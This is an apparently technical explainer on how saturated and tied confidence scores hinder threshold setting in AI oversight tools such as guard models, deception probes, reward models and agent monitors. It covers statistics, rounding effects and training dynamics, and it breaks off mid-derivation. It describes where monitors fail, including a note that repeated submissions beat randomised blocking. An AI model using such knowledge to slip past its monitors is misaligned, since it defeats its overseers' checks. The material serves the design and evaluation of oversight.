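# Saturated confidence scores and threshold setting in AI oversight tools

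## Scores, thresholds and four kinds of oversight tool

Developers of AI systems use automated tools to pick out harmful requests, dishonest answers and dangerous actions from the much larger volume of ordinary use. Most of these tools score each case and flag those that score at or above a threshold, which someone has to choose. Saturation occurs when scores pile up at the end of the scale, so that many different cases get the same or nearly the same score. This makes the threshold harder to choose and, in the worst case, leaves no usable threshold.

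A tool's false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases it flags, and its recall is the share of harmful cases it flags. Suppose a tool with a 1% FPR scores a million harmless conversations a day, which produces 10,000 false alarms. If the day's traffic also includes 100 harmful conversations and the tool flags all of them, 99% of its flags are still false.

Operators of real systems keep false positive rates well below 1%. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's filters against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards. An earlier version refused 0.38% of production traffic, or 3,800 exchanges in a million, which limited its use. The new version flagged 0.05%, or 500 in a million. Both figures count all flagged traffic, including harmful traffic, but in practice they are close to the false positive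 rates because most flagged cases are harmless where misuse is rare, as Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) point out in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*.

### What each tool reads and returns

Safety classifiers, also called guard models, label a user's prompt, a model's response or the whole exchange as safe or unsafe. Many are language models, and their score comes from the probability they give to the verdict word. Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, opens its answer with "safe" or "unsafe". *TWGuard* (2026) uses the probability of that opening word, so a probability of 0.9 gives a score of 0.9 if the word is "unsafe" and 0.1 if it is "safe". *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) instead supplies the beginning of the model's answer, up to the verdict, and compares the values the model computes at that point for "Safe" and "Unsafe".

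Those values are logits, unbounded numbers that have not yet been converted into probabilities. When there are only two words, the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) does the conversion, where z is the gap between the two logits. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a gap of 2 gives 0.88, a gap of 5 gives 0.993 and a gap of 10 gives 0.99995. The probability scale is very compressed near 0 and 1, so doubling the gap from 5 to 10 changes the probability by less than 0.01.

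A flag from a safety classifier can stop an exchange or send it on for a closer look. In one cascade that Cunningham and colleagues tested, a small model screened everything and passed about a tenth of the traffic to a larger model, and only the larger model's flag led to a refusal. The team set the small model's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of known attacks, however many false alarms resulted. They set the larger model's threshold so that it flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

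A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, usually with no upper or lower limit. Developers use that number to train other models, filter data or pick the best of several responses. The usual kind is based on the Bradley-Terry model of preferences, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives. If two responses have rewards r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is σ(r₁ − r₂). Training widens the gap between the rewards of chosen and rejected responses.

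Only the difference between the two rewards enters the formula, so adding 5 to every reward changes nothing. The added constant could even vary from prompt to prompt without affecting the training loss, because both responses in a training pair answer the same prompt. A reward of 3 on one prompt therefore may not mean the same as a reward of 3 on another. This does no harm when picking the best of several responses, which requires only ranking them. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark of reward-model accuracy, found that its results were a good guide to this use, but a less complete guide to how well a reward model works in training. The difference between prompts can cause problems when a tool blocks responses below a fixed reward, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends an extra calibration step before using rewards for safety gating.

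Deception probes look for signs of lying in a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes for each token (a word or piece of a word). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic recipe as a linear classifier, a contrasting pair of instructions and a simple dataset. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested a version at the UK AI Security Institute. Short factual statements followed an instruction either to be honest or to deceive, and the probe learned to distinguish the two conditions using the activations at the last few tokens. The score for a new answer was the mean over its tokens. The team then set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of answers to Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions.

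Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the arithmetic of probes built the same way and meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest probe takes a weighted sum of the activations at each token, averages the sums and adds a constant to give a logit. A sigmoid turns the logit into a score, and a score above the threshold triggers a countermeasure. They also tried using two thresholds. Cases below the lower threshold passed, cases above the upper one counted as attacks, and a language model decided those in between, which were about 8% of the total in one configuration. This design depends on the probe's doubtful cases receiving scores in the middle of the scale.

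In training, a lie detector's flag can determine who judges a response. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) examines SOLiD, which sends flagged responses to a more expensive and more discerning labeller, so every false positive wastes some of that labeller's effort. A variant, SOLiD-Defer, instead gives flagged responses a negative reward, so a false positive penalises a truthful answer.

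Agent monitors read the record of what an AI agent writes and does, including its calls to tools such as email or a web browser. A monitor is typically a language model with a prompt, and it outputs a number for how suspicious the record is. Operators call a monitor trusted when they assume that it is not working against them. Pramod and colleagues asked for a score from 1 to 10 and, for models they ran themselves, averaged five answers. *Back to Basics* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 100, where 0 means certainty that the agent did nothing suspicious, 50 means complete uncertainty and 100 means certainty that the agent did something unacceptable. The prompt also instructs the monitor to give scores of exactly 0 or 100 only rarely and not to use only multiples of 5 or 10.

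When a score reaches the threshold, the operator can block the agent before its next action or send the record to a human reviewer. The number of reviewers then determines how many false positives are tolerable, which fixes the FPR. If a monitor scores every message, one message at the threshold is enough to flag the whole record. The record's effective score is therefore its highest message score, and a long harmless record has more chances to reach the top of the scale than a short one.

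Stated scores are also used outside agent monitoring. Cooney and colleagues had a language model read another model's written reasoning and rate its confidence, from 0 to 10, that the other model had lied. They counted scores of 8 and above as lies, a threshold they chose by judgement rather than by tuning on data.

### FPR, recall and AUROC in fifteen cases

The measures are easiest to follow on a small invented example, with five harmful and ten harmless cases.

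| Score | Harmful cases | Harmless cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 6 |

A threshold of 0.60 flags four of the five harmful cases and two of the ten harmless ones, so recall is 80% and FPR is 20%. A threshold of 0.95 flags only two harmful cases and no harmless ones, so recall falls to 40% and FPR to 0%. Each pair of FPR and recall is called an operating point. The measure that matters most for a busy system is recall at 1% FPR, which is the recall at the lowest threshold that flags at most 1% of harmless cases. Here it is 40%, because the next threshold down, 0.90, has an FPR of 10%. With ten harmless cases, the FPR can only change in steps of 10 percentage points, and a test needs at least a hundred harmless cases to measure an FPR of exactly 1%.

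FPR and recall are each calculated from one class, so neither depends on how common harm is. Precision, the share of flags that are right, does depend on it. Precision is four in six at the 0.60 threshold, but it was about one in a hundred in the example of a million conversations. Pramod and colleagues leave out the F1 score, a popular blend of precision and recall, because benchmarks contain a much higher share of harmful cases than real traffic does.

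AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counted as half. The table has 5 × 10 = 50 such pairs, and the harmful cases' wins and half-counted ties total 45, so AUROC is 45/50 = 0.90. That looks much better than a recall of 40% because AUROC averages over thresholds. *One Curve, Different Weights* (Baranovski, 2026) shows that AUROC gives equal weight to acting on the top 10% of cases, the top 20% and so on, although an operator with a small budget acts only on the few highest-scoring cases.

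The gap can be wide in real tools. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour by AI agents, a probe for falsified statements reached an AUROC of 0.979. With its threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs, and at 1% it caught 18.9%. These figures alone do not establish whether saturation was the cause, because harmless turns that outrank deceptive ones at the top of the scale would produce the same drop.

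### Calibration, ranking and resolution

People often use "a good confidence score" to mean three different things. Calibration is agreement between stated probability and observed frequency: of the cases that score 0.8, about 80% should turn out harmful. Ranking is whether harmful cases score above harmless ones. Resolution is how many distinct values the score takes. A tool can have any one of these without the others, as two invented tools show:

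- A tool gives every harmful case 0.99 and every harmless case 0.98. It ranks perfectly, and a threshold of 0.99 makes no errors, but its calibration is terrible.
- A tool gives 900 cases a score of 0.02, of which 18 are harmful, and 100 cases a score of 0.82, of which 82 are harmful. Its calibration is perfect, but it has only two values.

The coarse tool is more awkward to deploy. Eighteen of its 900 harmless cases get the top score, so a threshold of 0.82 has an FPR of 2% and a recall of 82%. No threshold brings the FPR down to 1% except one that flags nothing. Its AUROC is also 0.90.

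Rescaling scores can correct calibration without changing the ranking of cases. If an operator squares both the threshold and every score between 0 and 1, each case stays on the same side of the threshold and every operating point remains available. The same is true of any rescaling that keeps higher scores higher, but no such rescaling can separate two cases that share a score.

Some common measures mix these properties. The Brier score is the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with harm counted as 1 and its absence as 0. Baranovski splits it into a penalty for probabilities that differ from the true ones and a part that depends on how well the scores separate the two classes. Two tools can therefore rank examples equally well and still get different Brier scores. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that the guard models WildGuard and Qwen3Guard ranked unsafe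 examples about as well as a new guard model, LLaDA-Guard, but had worse Brier scores. This difference might not matter to an operator who sets the threshold from data, but it might matter a good deal to one who relies on the default threshold of 0.5.

Resolution depends partly on how the operator collects the score. A single answer on a scale of 1 to 10 has ten possible values, while the mean of five such answers has 46. Averaging only adds resolution if the answers differ, because a monitor that outputs 10 every time still has a mean of 10.

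### Crowded scores and tied scores

Saturation covers two situations that look alike on a chart. In polarization, most scores lie near the two ends of the scale but may still differ, as 0.9991 differs from 0.9996. In a tie, two or more cases have exactly the same score. A threshold can separate scores that differ only slightly, even if it is inconvenient to set, but it cannot separate tied scores.

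Chegini and colleagues found polarized scores in their fine-tuned safety classifier. When it wrote out its reasoning before the verdict, most of its scores fell between 0 and 0.1 or between 0.9 and 1.0, including in cases it got wrong. When it answered directly, more scores fell between 0.3 and 0.7. Tied scores are easier to see in an agent monitor that Pramod and colleagues built but left out of their main comparison. About a quarter of harmless records received the highest possible score, so the lowest non-zero FPR that any threshold could reach, the saturation floor, was about 25%, above the 10% budget.

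Storing too few decimals can also turn crowded scores into tied ones. Logits of 10 and 12 are far apart, but their sigmoids are 0.99995 and 0.99999, which both become 1.0000 in a log that keeps four decimals. Someone who kept the logits can still rank the two cases.

Saturated scores may be tied or only crowded together, and the remedies differ. Ties require more samples or a finer readout (the rule that turns a model's output or internal state into a score). If the scores are crowded but distinct, more decimals or a threshold on the logits may be enough. If recall at 1% FPR stays low even then, the tool is ranking harmless cases above harmful ones, and changing the scale won't fix that. A histogram with bars a tenth of the scale wide can't distinguish these explanations, since 0.91 and 1.00 fall in the same bar. The share of harmless cases at exactly the top score is far more informative,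 and anyone who has kept the raw scores can calculate it.

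## Theory: what tied and crowded scores do to a threshold

Suppose a tool scores 10,000 harmless cases and 100 harmful ones, and gives its top score, 1.00, to 150 of the harmless cases and 60 of the harmful ones. The operator can tolerate an FPR of 1%, or 100 false alarms. A threshold of 1.00 catches 60 harmful cases but also flags all 150 tied harmless ones, which is over the limit. A lower threshold flags at least the same 210 cases, and a higher one flags nothing. No threshold catches any harmful cases within the limit, even though the tool gave its top score to 60% of the harmful cases and only 1.5% of the harmless ones.

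### The saturation floor

In general, if a share φ of harmless cases has the top score, every threshold at or below that score flags all of them, so the FPR is at least φ. Every threshold above it flags nothing. Pramod and colleagues state this for agent monitors and conclude that a monitor has no operating point within an FPR limit of α when φ is larger than α. For such monitors, they report, instead of recall, the lowest FPR any threshold can reach.

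The top score is the highest score any case receives, which may be lower than the scale allows. A monitor that never scores above 8 out of 10 has a saturation floor if some harmless cases get an 8. A floor of zero may not help the operator much. If one harmful case gets a 10 and 1.5% of harmless cases get a 9, a threshold of 10 meets the 1% limit but catches only that case.

A tie further down the scale can leave part of the FPR limit unused. The ROC curve, whose area is the AUROC, plots recall against FPR for every threshold. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026), which tests alarms for industrial plants, treats this curve as a staircase, because a real threshold can reach only its corners. A large tie makes a wide step. If 40 harmless cases score above a tie of 150 more, lowering the threshold to include the tie raises the FPR from 0.4% to 1.9%, so an operator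 with a 1% limit has to stop at 0.4%.

The floor is higher when one message is enough to flag a whole record. If 0.1% of harmless messages get the top score, and scores are independent, a harmless record of 20 messages gets flagged with probability 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. A monitor well within the limit for single messages then exceeds it for records. The floor can also differ between kinds of traffic. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), which examines activation probes as agent monitors, points out that meeting a limit on the overall FPR does not guarantee that each group of tasks meets it. If all 150 tied harmless cases came from 1,000 coding tasks, the floor would be 15% for coding and zero for everything else.

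### Flagging tied cases at random

An operator can meet the 1% limit by flagging each tied case with probability 2/3. On average, this flags 100 of the 150 harmless cases and 40 of the 60 harmful ones. If a share h of harmful cases has the top score, average recall is h × α/φ, which here is 0.6 × 0.01/0.015 = 0.4. Precision stays at 29%, since 40 out of 140 is the same proportion as 60 out of 210.

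Baranovski shows that flagging a score with some probability is equivalent to drawing the threshold at random. In the example, the threshold is 1.00 two times out of three and higher than 1.00 the rest of the time. Random flagging can therefore reach any point on the straight line between two corners of the staircase.

The FPR is 1% only on average. With a separate draw for each case, the number of false alarms usually falls between 88 and 112. An operator with room for exactly 140 reviews could instead draw 140 of the 210 tied cases at random. *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026), which compares ways of choosing which of a language model's maths answers to check, gives a formula for the average number of errors reviewers would find. If j reviews remain for a tie of G cases, of which W are errors, the average is j × W/G. With 140 reviews and 210 tied cases, 60 of them harmful, that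 is again 40.

Random flagging suits a review queue better than an automatic block. If each attempt gets a fresh draw with a 2/3 chance of being blocked, an attacker who submits the same request five times has a 1 − (2/3)⁵, or 87%, chance of getting through at least once.

Software often breaks ties without anyone having chosen a rule, for instance by keeping cases in file order. Yang, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval*, examined this in systems that rank documents by relevance. One of their datasets listed every relevant item before the irrelevant ones, so every tie broke in the system's favour. If a safety benchmark likewise stored its harmful cases first, an evaluation of the top 140 cases in the example would report 60 catches, although the average over all orders is 40 and the worst order gives none. Yang and colleagues calculate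 the average, best and worst results for retrieval systems.

A finer score, such as one with more decimals, can replace the random draw. It will almost always produce a threshold that meets the limit, but so does random flagging, so the finer score is an improvement only if it catches more harmful cases. If it is unrelated to harm within the tie, a threshold that flags 100 of the 150 harmless cases will also flag about two-thirds of the harmful ones, which is 40. If it flags 50 harmful cases along with those 100 harmless ones, it is better than the random draw. If it flags only 25, perhaps because long harmless cases get especially high scores, it is worse.

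### What rescaling leaves unchanged

Applying a strictly increasing function g to the scores leaves every operating point available, because s ≥ t exactly when g(s) ≥ g(t). Recall at 1% FPR, AUROC and the saturation floor therefore stay the same. Gulati and Wunder leave calibration measures out of their paper because every result in it depends only on the order of the scores.

Temperature scaling divides logits by a positive number, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. With two verdict words, a temperature of 5 lowers the probabilities for logits of 5 and 10 from 0.993 and 0.99995 to 0.73 and 0.88. The scores look less saturated and may be better calibrated, but the cases stay in the same order. If recall at a fixed FPR changes after temperature scaling of a binary score, something else, such as rounding, must have caused it.

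With three or more labels, temperature can change the ranking of cases. *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) explains that the softmax function, which extends the sigmoid to several labels, depends on all the logits. Take a classifier with the labels "safe", "borderline" and "unsafe". In case A, both other labels have logits 1 below "unsafe". In case B, they are 0.3 and 3 below. At a temperature of 1, the probability of "unsafe" is 0.576 for A and 0.558 for B, so A ranks higher. At a temperature of 4, the probabilities are 0.391 and 0.417, so B ranks higher.

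When a tool averages several scores for each record, the ranking can also depend on whether it averages logits or probabilities. Suppose it reads two passages of each record and gives one record logits of 12 and 0, and another 4 and 4. The first record has the higher mean logit, 6 against 4, but the lower mean probability, 0.75 against 0.98. An operator who averages scores should therefore test the choice of scale on data.

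### How rounding creates ties

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the computed sigmoid stops being strictly increasing near 1. Many language models use a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which can represent 0.99609375 and 1 but nothing in between. Any probability above the midpoint, 1 − 1/512 or about 0.998, rounds to 1. The sigmoid reaches this midpoint when eᶻ = 511, so every z above about 6.2 gives a score of exactly 1. The same calculation works for other formats.

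| Format | Largest value below 1 | Logit above which the probability rounds to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 0.996 | 6.2 |
| FP16 (another 16-bit format) | 0.9995 | 8.3 |
| 32-bit | 0.99999994 | 17.3 |
| 64-bit | 1 − 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 37.4 |

Software that rounds at every step of the calculation can reach 1 at slightly lower logits than these.

Yang and colleagues describe a small document-ranking model that, in bfloat16, gave several documents a score of exactly 1 for the same query. With about one line of code, they converted the logits to 32-bit numbers before applying the softmax, and the top scores then included 0.99948 and 0.99933. On one benchmark, this change cut the gap between the best and worst results that tie-breaking could produce from 25.6 points to 1.1 on a 100-point scale.

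They also argue that ranking by the logits would add nothing, because the slope of the sigmoid is never more than 1/4. But this bound limits only how far apart two probabilities can be, not how close. In 32-bit arithmetic, logits of 18 and 20 both give a probability of exactly 1. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) found that rounding in 32-bit arithmetic lowered the AUROC for detecting an image classifier's own errors by 9% on one dataset and 5.47% on another.

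That paper recommends either 64-bit numbers or temperature scaling before the softmax. Temperature scaling can help because it comes before the rounding. In the binary case, a temperature of 2 raises the 32-bit limit from a logit of 17.3 to 34.7. Temperature scaling can't help with scores that software has already saved as 1.

The simplest precaution is to store logits. With two verdict words, the tool can store the gap between their logits. With more labels, the equivalent is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of "unsafe". *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) used this measure to choose between image crops whose probabilities had all reached 1. Software should calculate this value directly from the logits, as the "unsafe" logit minus the log of the summed exponentials of the others, because p may have rounded to 1. Storing the probability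 of "safe" also works, since floating-point formats have much finer steps near 0 than near 1. When the gap between two logits is 20, the 32-bit probability of "unsafe" is exactly 1, but that of "safe" is 2.1 × 10⁻⁹.

Logits can also be too coarse, since bfloat16 values between 8 and 16 come in steps of 1/16. In *Same Model, Different People* (2026), rounding the label logits of two language models to bfloat16 left 132 and 177 records tied at the decision threshold on an income dataset. Rounding to FP16 left only 10 and 26. With bfloat16 scores, Yang and colleagues found an average of 81 distinct values among the top 100 documents for each query. Converting the logits to 32-bit raised this only to 84. That conversion removed much of the instability at the top of the ranking, but it could not recover differences already lost to rounding inside the model. Running the whole model in 32-bit gave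 almost 100 distinct values.

Scores can be crowded without ties becoming a serious problem. Gulati and Wunder scored answers by the probability a language model gave to "yes" when asked whether each answer was correct. Across six combinations of model and dataset, between 68% and 96% of these scores were within 0.02 of 0 or 1. Yet the tie at the cutoff for reviewing 5% of answers never contained more than two answers, so tie-breaking had almost no effect on which answers were selected for review.

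### What AUROC hides and partial AUROC adds

AUROC can be high even when there is no usable threshold. In the example, suppose the 40 harmful cases outside the tie all outrank the 9,850 harmless cases outside it. The harmful case then scores higher in 985,000 of the million harmful-harmless pairs and ties in 9,000, which gives an AUROC of 0.9895. If a finer score put all 60 tied harmful cases above all 150 tied harmless ones, AUROC would rise by less than 0.005, to 0.994, but recall at 1% FPR would rise from zero to 60%.

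A tool with a much lower AUROC can be more useful. Suppose it ranks 70 of the 100 harmful cases above every harmless case and places the other 30 at random. Its AUROC is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, but it catches at least 70% of harmful cases at 1% FPR.

This happens because AUROC gives equal weight to large and small review budgets. Gulati and Wunder prove that recall averaged over every possible budget, from no cases to all of them, equals π/2 + (1 − π) × AUROC, where π is the share of cases that are errors. In one of their experiments, the model's stated verdict probability had an AUROC of 0.873 and a probe of its activations had 0.858, a difference too small to be conclusive. But when reviewers could check only 5% of answers, the probe found 9.3 percentage points more of the errors.

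Partial AUROC is the area under the ROC curve between two chosen FPRs, usually divided by the distance between them so that it equals average recall over that range. *Support Vector Algorithms for Optimizing the Partial Area Under the ROC Curve* (2016) gives an example of two scoring functions where the one with the higher AUROC has the lower partial AUROC between FPRs of 10% and 20%.

For the 10,000-case example, the natural range is from 0% to 1%. With random flagging, recall rises in a straight line from 0% to 40% over this range, so partial AUROC is 0.20. If a finer score separated the tied cases perfectly, partial AUROC would be 0.60. The difference between 0.20 and 0.60 shows the problem far more clearly than the difference between 0.9895 and 0.994. Partial AUROC also depends on how the evaluator treats ties. An evaluator who counts only the thresholds that exist gets 0 instead of 0.20,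 so a report of partial AUROC should state the tie rule.

Operating points with too little recall to be useful can still raise partial AUROC. *Two-Way Partial AUC and Its Properties* (2015) proposes a version that sets both a maximum FPR and a minimum recall. If the operator needs an FPR of at most 1% and recall of at least 50%, the example scores zero on this version, because even random flagging reaches only 40% recall. Both versions average over a range, so an operator who has chosen one FPR limit also needs the recall at that limit. Both also depend on few cases. In a test with 1,000 harmless cases, only the ten highest-scoring ones determine the curve between 0% and 1% FPR.

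### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

So far the example has treated the FPR measured on 10,000 cases as the true one. In practice, an operator chooses a threshold from a sample and wants the FPR to stay low on future traffic. One cautious rule is to flag only cases that score strictly above the highest harmless score in the sample. The true FPR can then exceed 1% only if every sampled harmless case fell outside the top 1% of harmless scores. For n independent cases, the probability of this is 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 299. An operator therefore needs 299 harmless cases to be 95% confident that the FPR is at most 1%, and 2,995 to be as confident that it is at most 0.1%.

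This result belongs to Neyman-Pearson classification, a branch of statistics concerned with maximizing recall within a limit on the FPR. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) proves the general version. For an FPR limit of α and a permitted chance δ of exceeding it, the smallest sufficient sample size is log δ / log(1 − α), rounded up.

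Larger samples allow a lower threshold, which improves recall. Suppose c of the n sampled harmless cases score above the threshold. The chance that the true FPR exceeds α is at most the chance of getting c or fewer heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability α. For a 1% limit and 95% confidence, c can be at most 0 with 299 cases, 4 with 1,000 and 83 with 10,000. The measured FPR can therefore be at most 0%, 0.4% and 0.83% respectively, and the safety margin below the 1% limit shrinks as the sample grows.

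Many operators choose the lowest threshold whose measured FPR is within the limit. Tong and colleagues tested this on 1,000 simulated datasets with a 5% limit, and the true FPR exceeded the limit in about half of them. Choosing the threshold by cross-validation, which splits the data into parts and averages the error over them, did no better. Their rule kept the FPR within the limit at least 95% of the time.

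A weaker guarantee needs fewer cases. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, test whether a language model has memorised a passage by comparing the passage's score with the scores of N similar passages from outside the training data. Requiring a score above all N gives an FPR of at most 1/(N + 1), so 99 passages are enough for 1%. But this bound applies to the average FPR over all the samples the team might have drawn. If scores have no ties, a threshold set from 99 cases has a 37% chance (0.99⁹⁹) of having a true FPR above 1%. An operator who sets one threshold and uses it for months probably wants the stronger guarantee.

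Tong and colleagues' limit on the chance of failure is exact when scores are continuous, meaning that ties have probability zero. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) proves a similar result for classifiers that can decline to decide. With ties, the true chance of failure can be lower than the formula gives. In the example, 1.5% of harmless cases have the top score, so a sample of 299 harmless cases from the same source contains at least one top score with probability 98.9%. The rule then requires a score above 1.00 and never flags anything. In the other 1.1% of samples, the threshold falls below the tie and the FPR is at least 1.5%. The rule therefore breaks the FPR limit much less often than the permitted 5%, but only because it flags nothing in almost all samples.

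The words "strictly above" are essential because an operator who flags cases at or above the highest harmless score would flag the whole tie in 98.9% of samples, with an FPR of at least 1.5%. An operator who flags at or above the threshold has to set it at the next possible score up, which may not exist in a saturated tool.

All of these sample sizes apply only if the cases are independent and come from the same source as future traffic. Three hundred messages from ten conversations provide much less information than three hundred separate conversations. The cases also must not have been used to train the tool, because its scores on training examples can be misleadingly low.

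### Small drifts in a crowded tail

When scores are crowded but distinct, the operator can find a threshold with the right FPR, but the FPR may not stay there for long. Suppose the 150 harmless cases at the top are spread evenly between 0.99 and 1 instead of sharing a score. A threshold of about 0.9933 flags 100 of them. If every score then rises by 0.002, the same threshold flags 130, and the FPR goes from 1% to 1.3%. Rounding the threshold to 0.99 would flag all 150. If the 150 cases were spread between 0.5 and 1, a rise of 0.002 would add less than one false alarm on average. For small drifts, the change in FPR is roughly the size of the drift times the density of harmless scores at the threshold.

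This is consistent with the earlier point that rescaling makes no difference, because the effect of drift depends on the scale on which it occurs. Suppose a model update adds 0.1 to every logit. If the number of harmless cases above the threshold halves each time the threshold rises by 1 logit, the FPR rises from 1% to 1.07%. If it halves with each rise of 0.1, the FPR doubles to 2%. Converting the logits to probabilities would change neither figure. Storing logits protects against errors that arise on the probability scale, such as rounding, but not against changes in the model or its traffic.

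Some drift comes from the hardware and software that run the model. Yang and colleagues note that a model running at low precision can give different outputs for the same input, depending on how many inputs it processes together. In bfloat16, the next score below 1 is 0.996. A case near the boundary could score 1 in one run and 0.996 in the next, and a threshold of 1 would flag it only the first time.

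Collecting more cases does not make a crowded threshold less sensitive to drift. Tong and colleagues' formula uses only the number of cases and their ranks, so crowding does not make sampling error worse. One protection against drift is to recheck the FPR regularly on recent harmless traffic. Another is to flag a fixed number of the highest-scoring cases each day, since adding the same amount to every score leaves their order unchanged. The second method works for a review queue, but not for a filter that must accept or block each request as it arrives.

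## Theory: why training and written reasoning push scores to the extremes

Ordinary ways of building oversight tools produce crowded and tied scores. Training on log loss enlarges logits, and reinforcement learning that rewards correct verdicts can turn a moderate probability into near-certainty. A model that writes out its reasoning bases its verdict on one line of argument, and a model asked for a numerical score tends to give one of a few round numbers. Some of these mechanisms only crowd scores together, while others create ties or put harmless cases above harmful ones.

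### Log loss and growing logits

Developers usually train a classifier to minimise log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. For example, a classifier with one weight might have two training cases, a harmful one with a logit of 1 and a harmless one with a logit of −1. Both are on the correct side of zero, and the mean loss is 0.313. Doubling the weight changes the logits to 2 and −2 and lowers the loss to 0.127. With ten times the original weight, the loss is 0.00005. The loss keeps falling as the weight grows, but never reaches zero.

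*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves the general result for linear classifiers when the data are separable, meaning that some set of weights classifies every training case correctly. The loss then has no minimum at any finite weights. Gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, drives the training logits towards plus infinity for harmful cases and minus infinity for harmless ones.

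For the training cases closest to the boundary, the logit grows slowly. Its size is roughly the natural logarithm of the number of training steps plus a constant, so ten times as many steps add only about 2.3. Probabilities round to 1 at a logit of 6.2 in bfloat16 and 17.3 in 32-bit. Getting from the first to the second would take about 66,000 times as many steps, so this mechanism is much more likely to produce ties in low-precision scores than in 32-bit ones.

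Soudry and colleagues' theorem covers small learning steps, and *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) extends it to large constant ones. Other training methods, such as Adam, can produce a different boundary, but any method that drives the loss to zero on separable data makes the weights grow. Stopping training early or penalizing large weights limits this growth.

Log loss doesn't push logits to the extremes when the training cases aren't separable. If ten training cases look identical to the classifier and seven of them are harmful, the loss is lowest at a probability of 0.7, which is a logit of only 0.85. But a large model can usually tell its training cases apart, and if each case has a single label, the loss keeps falling as the logits become more extreme.

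Uniformly larger weights, like a lower temperature, push the probabilities toward 0 and 1 without reordering the cases. The classifier may become more accurate as this happens. Soudry and colleagues trained an image classifier for 4,000 passes through its data. Between pass 50 and pass 4,000, the size of its last-layer weights doubled and its error rate on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. Its loss on those images still rose from 0.52 to 1.18, because it made its remaining mistakes with more confidence.

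However, log loss does little to rank cases that already have extreme scores. The slope of the loss for a harmful case is one minus the probability the classifier gives to "harmful". At a probability of 0.5 the slope is 0.5, but at 0.993 it is only 0.007, so training does little to move a harmful case from 0.993 to 0.999. An operator with a 1% FPR limit depends on how cases are ranked within these extreme scores.

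The same problem can return after training, when a developer fits a temperature to calibrate the tool. If the tool classifies every calibration case correctly, log loss keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero, and dividing the logits by a tiny temperature makes them enormous. For this reason, Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) limit the temperature in *Narrow Decision Models*.

### Score margins in reward models

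The Bradley-Terry loss for a reward model is −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ is the reward of the chosen response and r₂ that of the rejected one. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls it the default for pairwise preference data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this is logistic regression on reward differences, so the argument about separable data carries over, with the margin r₁ − r₂ in place of the logit. Once every chosen response scores above its rejected partner, doubling all the weights of a linear reward model doubles every margin. Raising a margin from 3 to 6 reduces the loss from 0.049 to 0.002, so training keeps widening the margins.

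Wider margins spread the raw rewards out, and scores crowd together only when a developer converts the margins to probabilities. Picking the best of several responses works as before, but a fixed threshold becomes less reliable. If further training doubles every reward, a filter that blocks responses below 3 now lets through responses that used to score 1.5.

Very large margins are also hard to estimate, because people's choices between an excellent response and a terrible one show which is better but very little about the size of the gap. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) derives a limit on the error in an estimated reward difference. The limit includes the factor 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability that people prefer one response. This factor is 4 when p is 0.5 and about 101 when p is 0.99. The paper therefore recommends comparing responses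 whose rewards are fairly close.

### Reinforcement learning with a 0/1 reward

Developers can also train an oversight model by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when its verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. Suppose that 70% of the cases that look a certain way to the model are harmful. If the model answers "unsafe" with probability q, its expected reward is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), or 0.3 + 0.4q. The model maximizes this at q = 1, by answering "unsafe" every time. Under log loss or the Brier score, the best probability would be 0.7. Antunes and colleagues expect a 0/1 reward to produce overconfident models because it measures accuracy and does not reward honest probabilities.

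Many training recipes add a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is usually the model as it was before this training. The penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Let q₀ be the reference model's probability of "unsafe", and let R₁ and R₀ be the expected rewards for answering "unsafe" and "safe". Training then maximises

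qR₁ + (1 − q)R₀ − β[q log(q/q₀) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − q₀))].

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives

R₁ − R₀ = β[log(q/(1 − q)) − log(q₀/(1 − q₀))],

and rearranging gives

q/(1 − q) = q₀/(1 − q₀) × exp((R₁ − R₀)/β).

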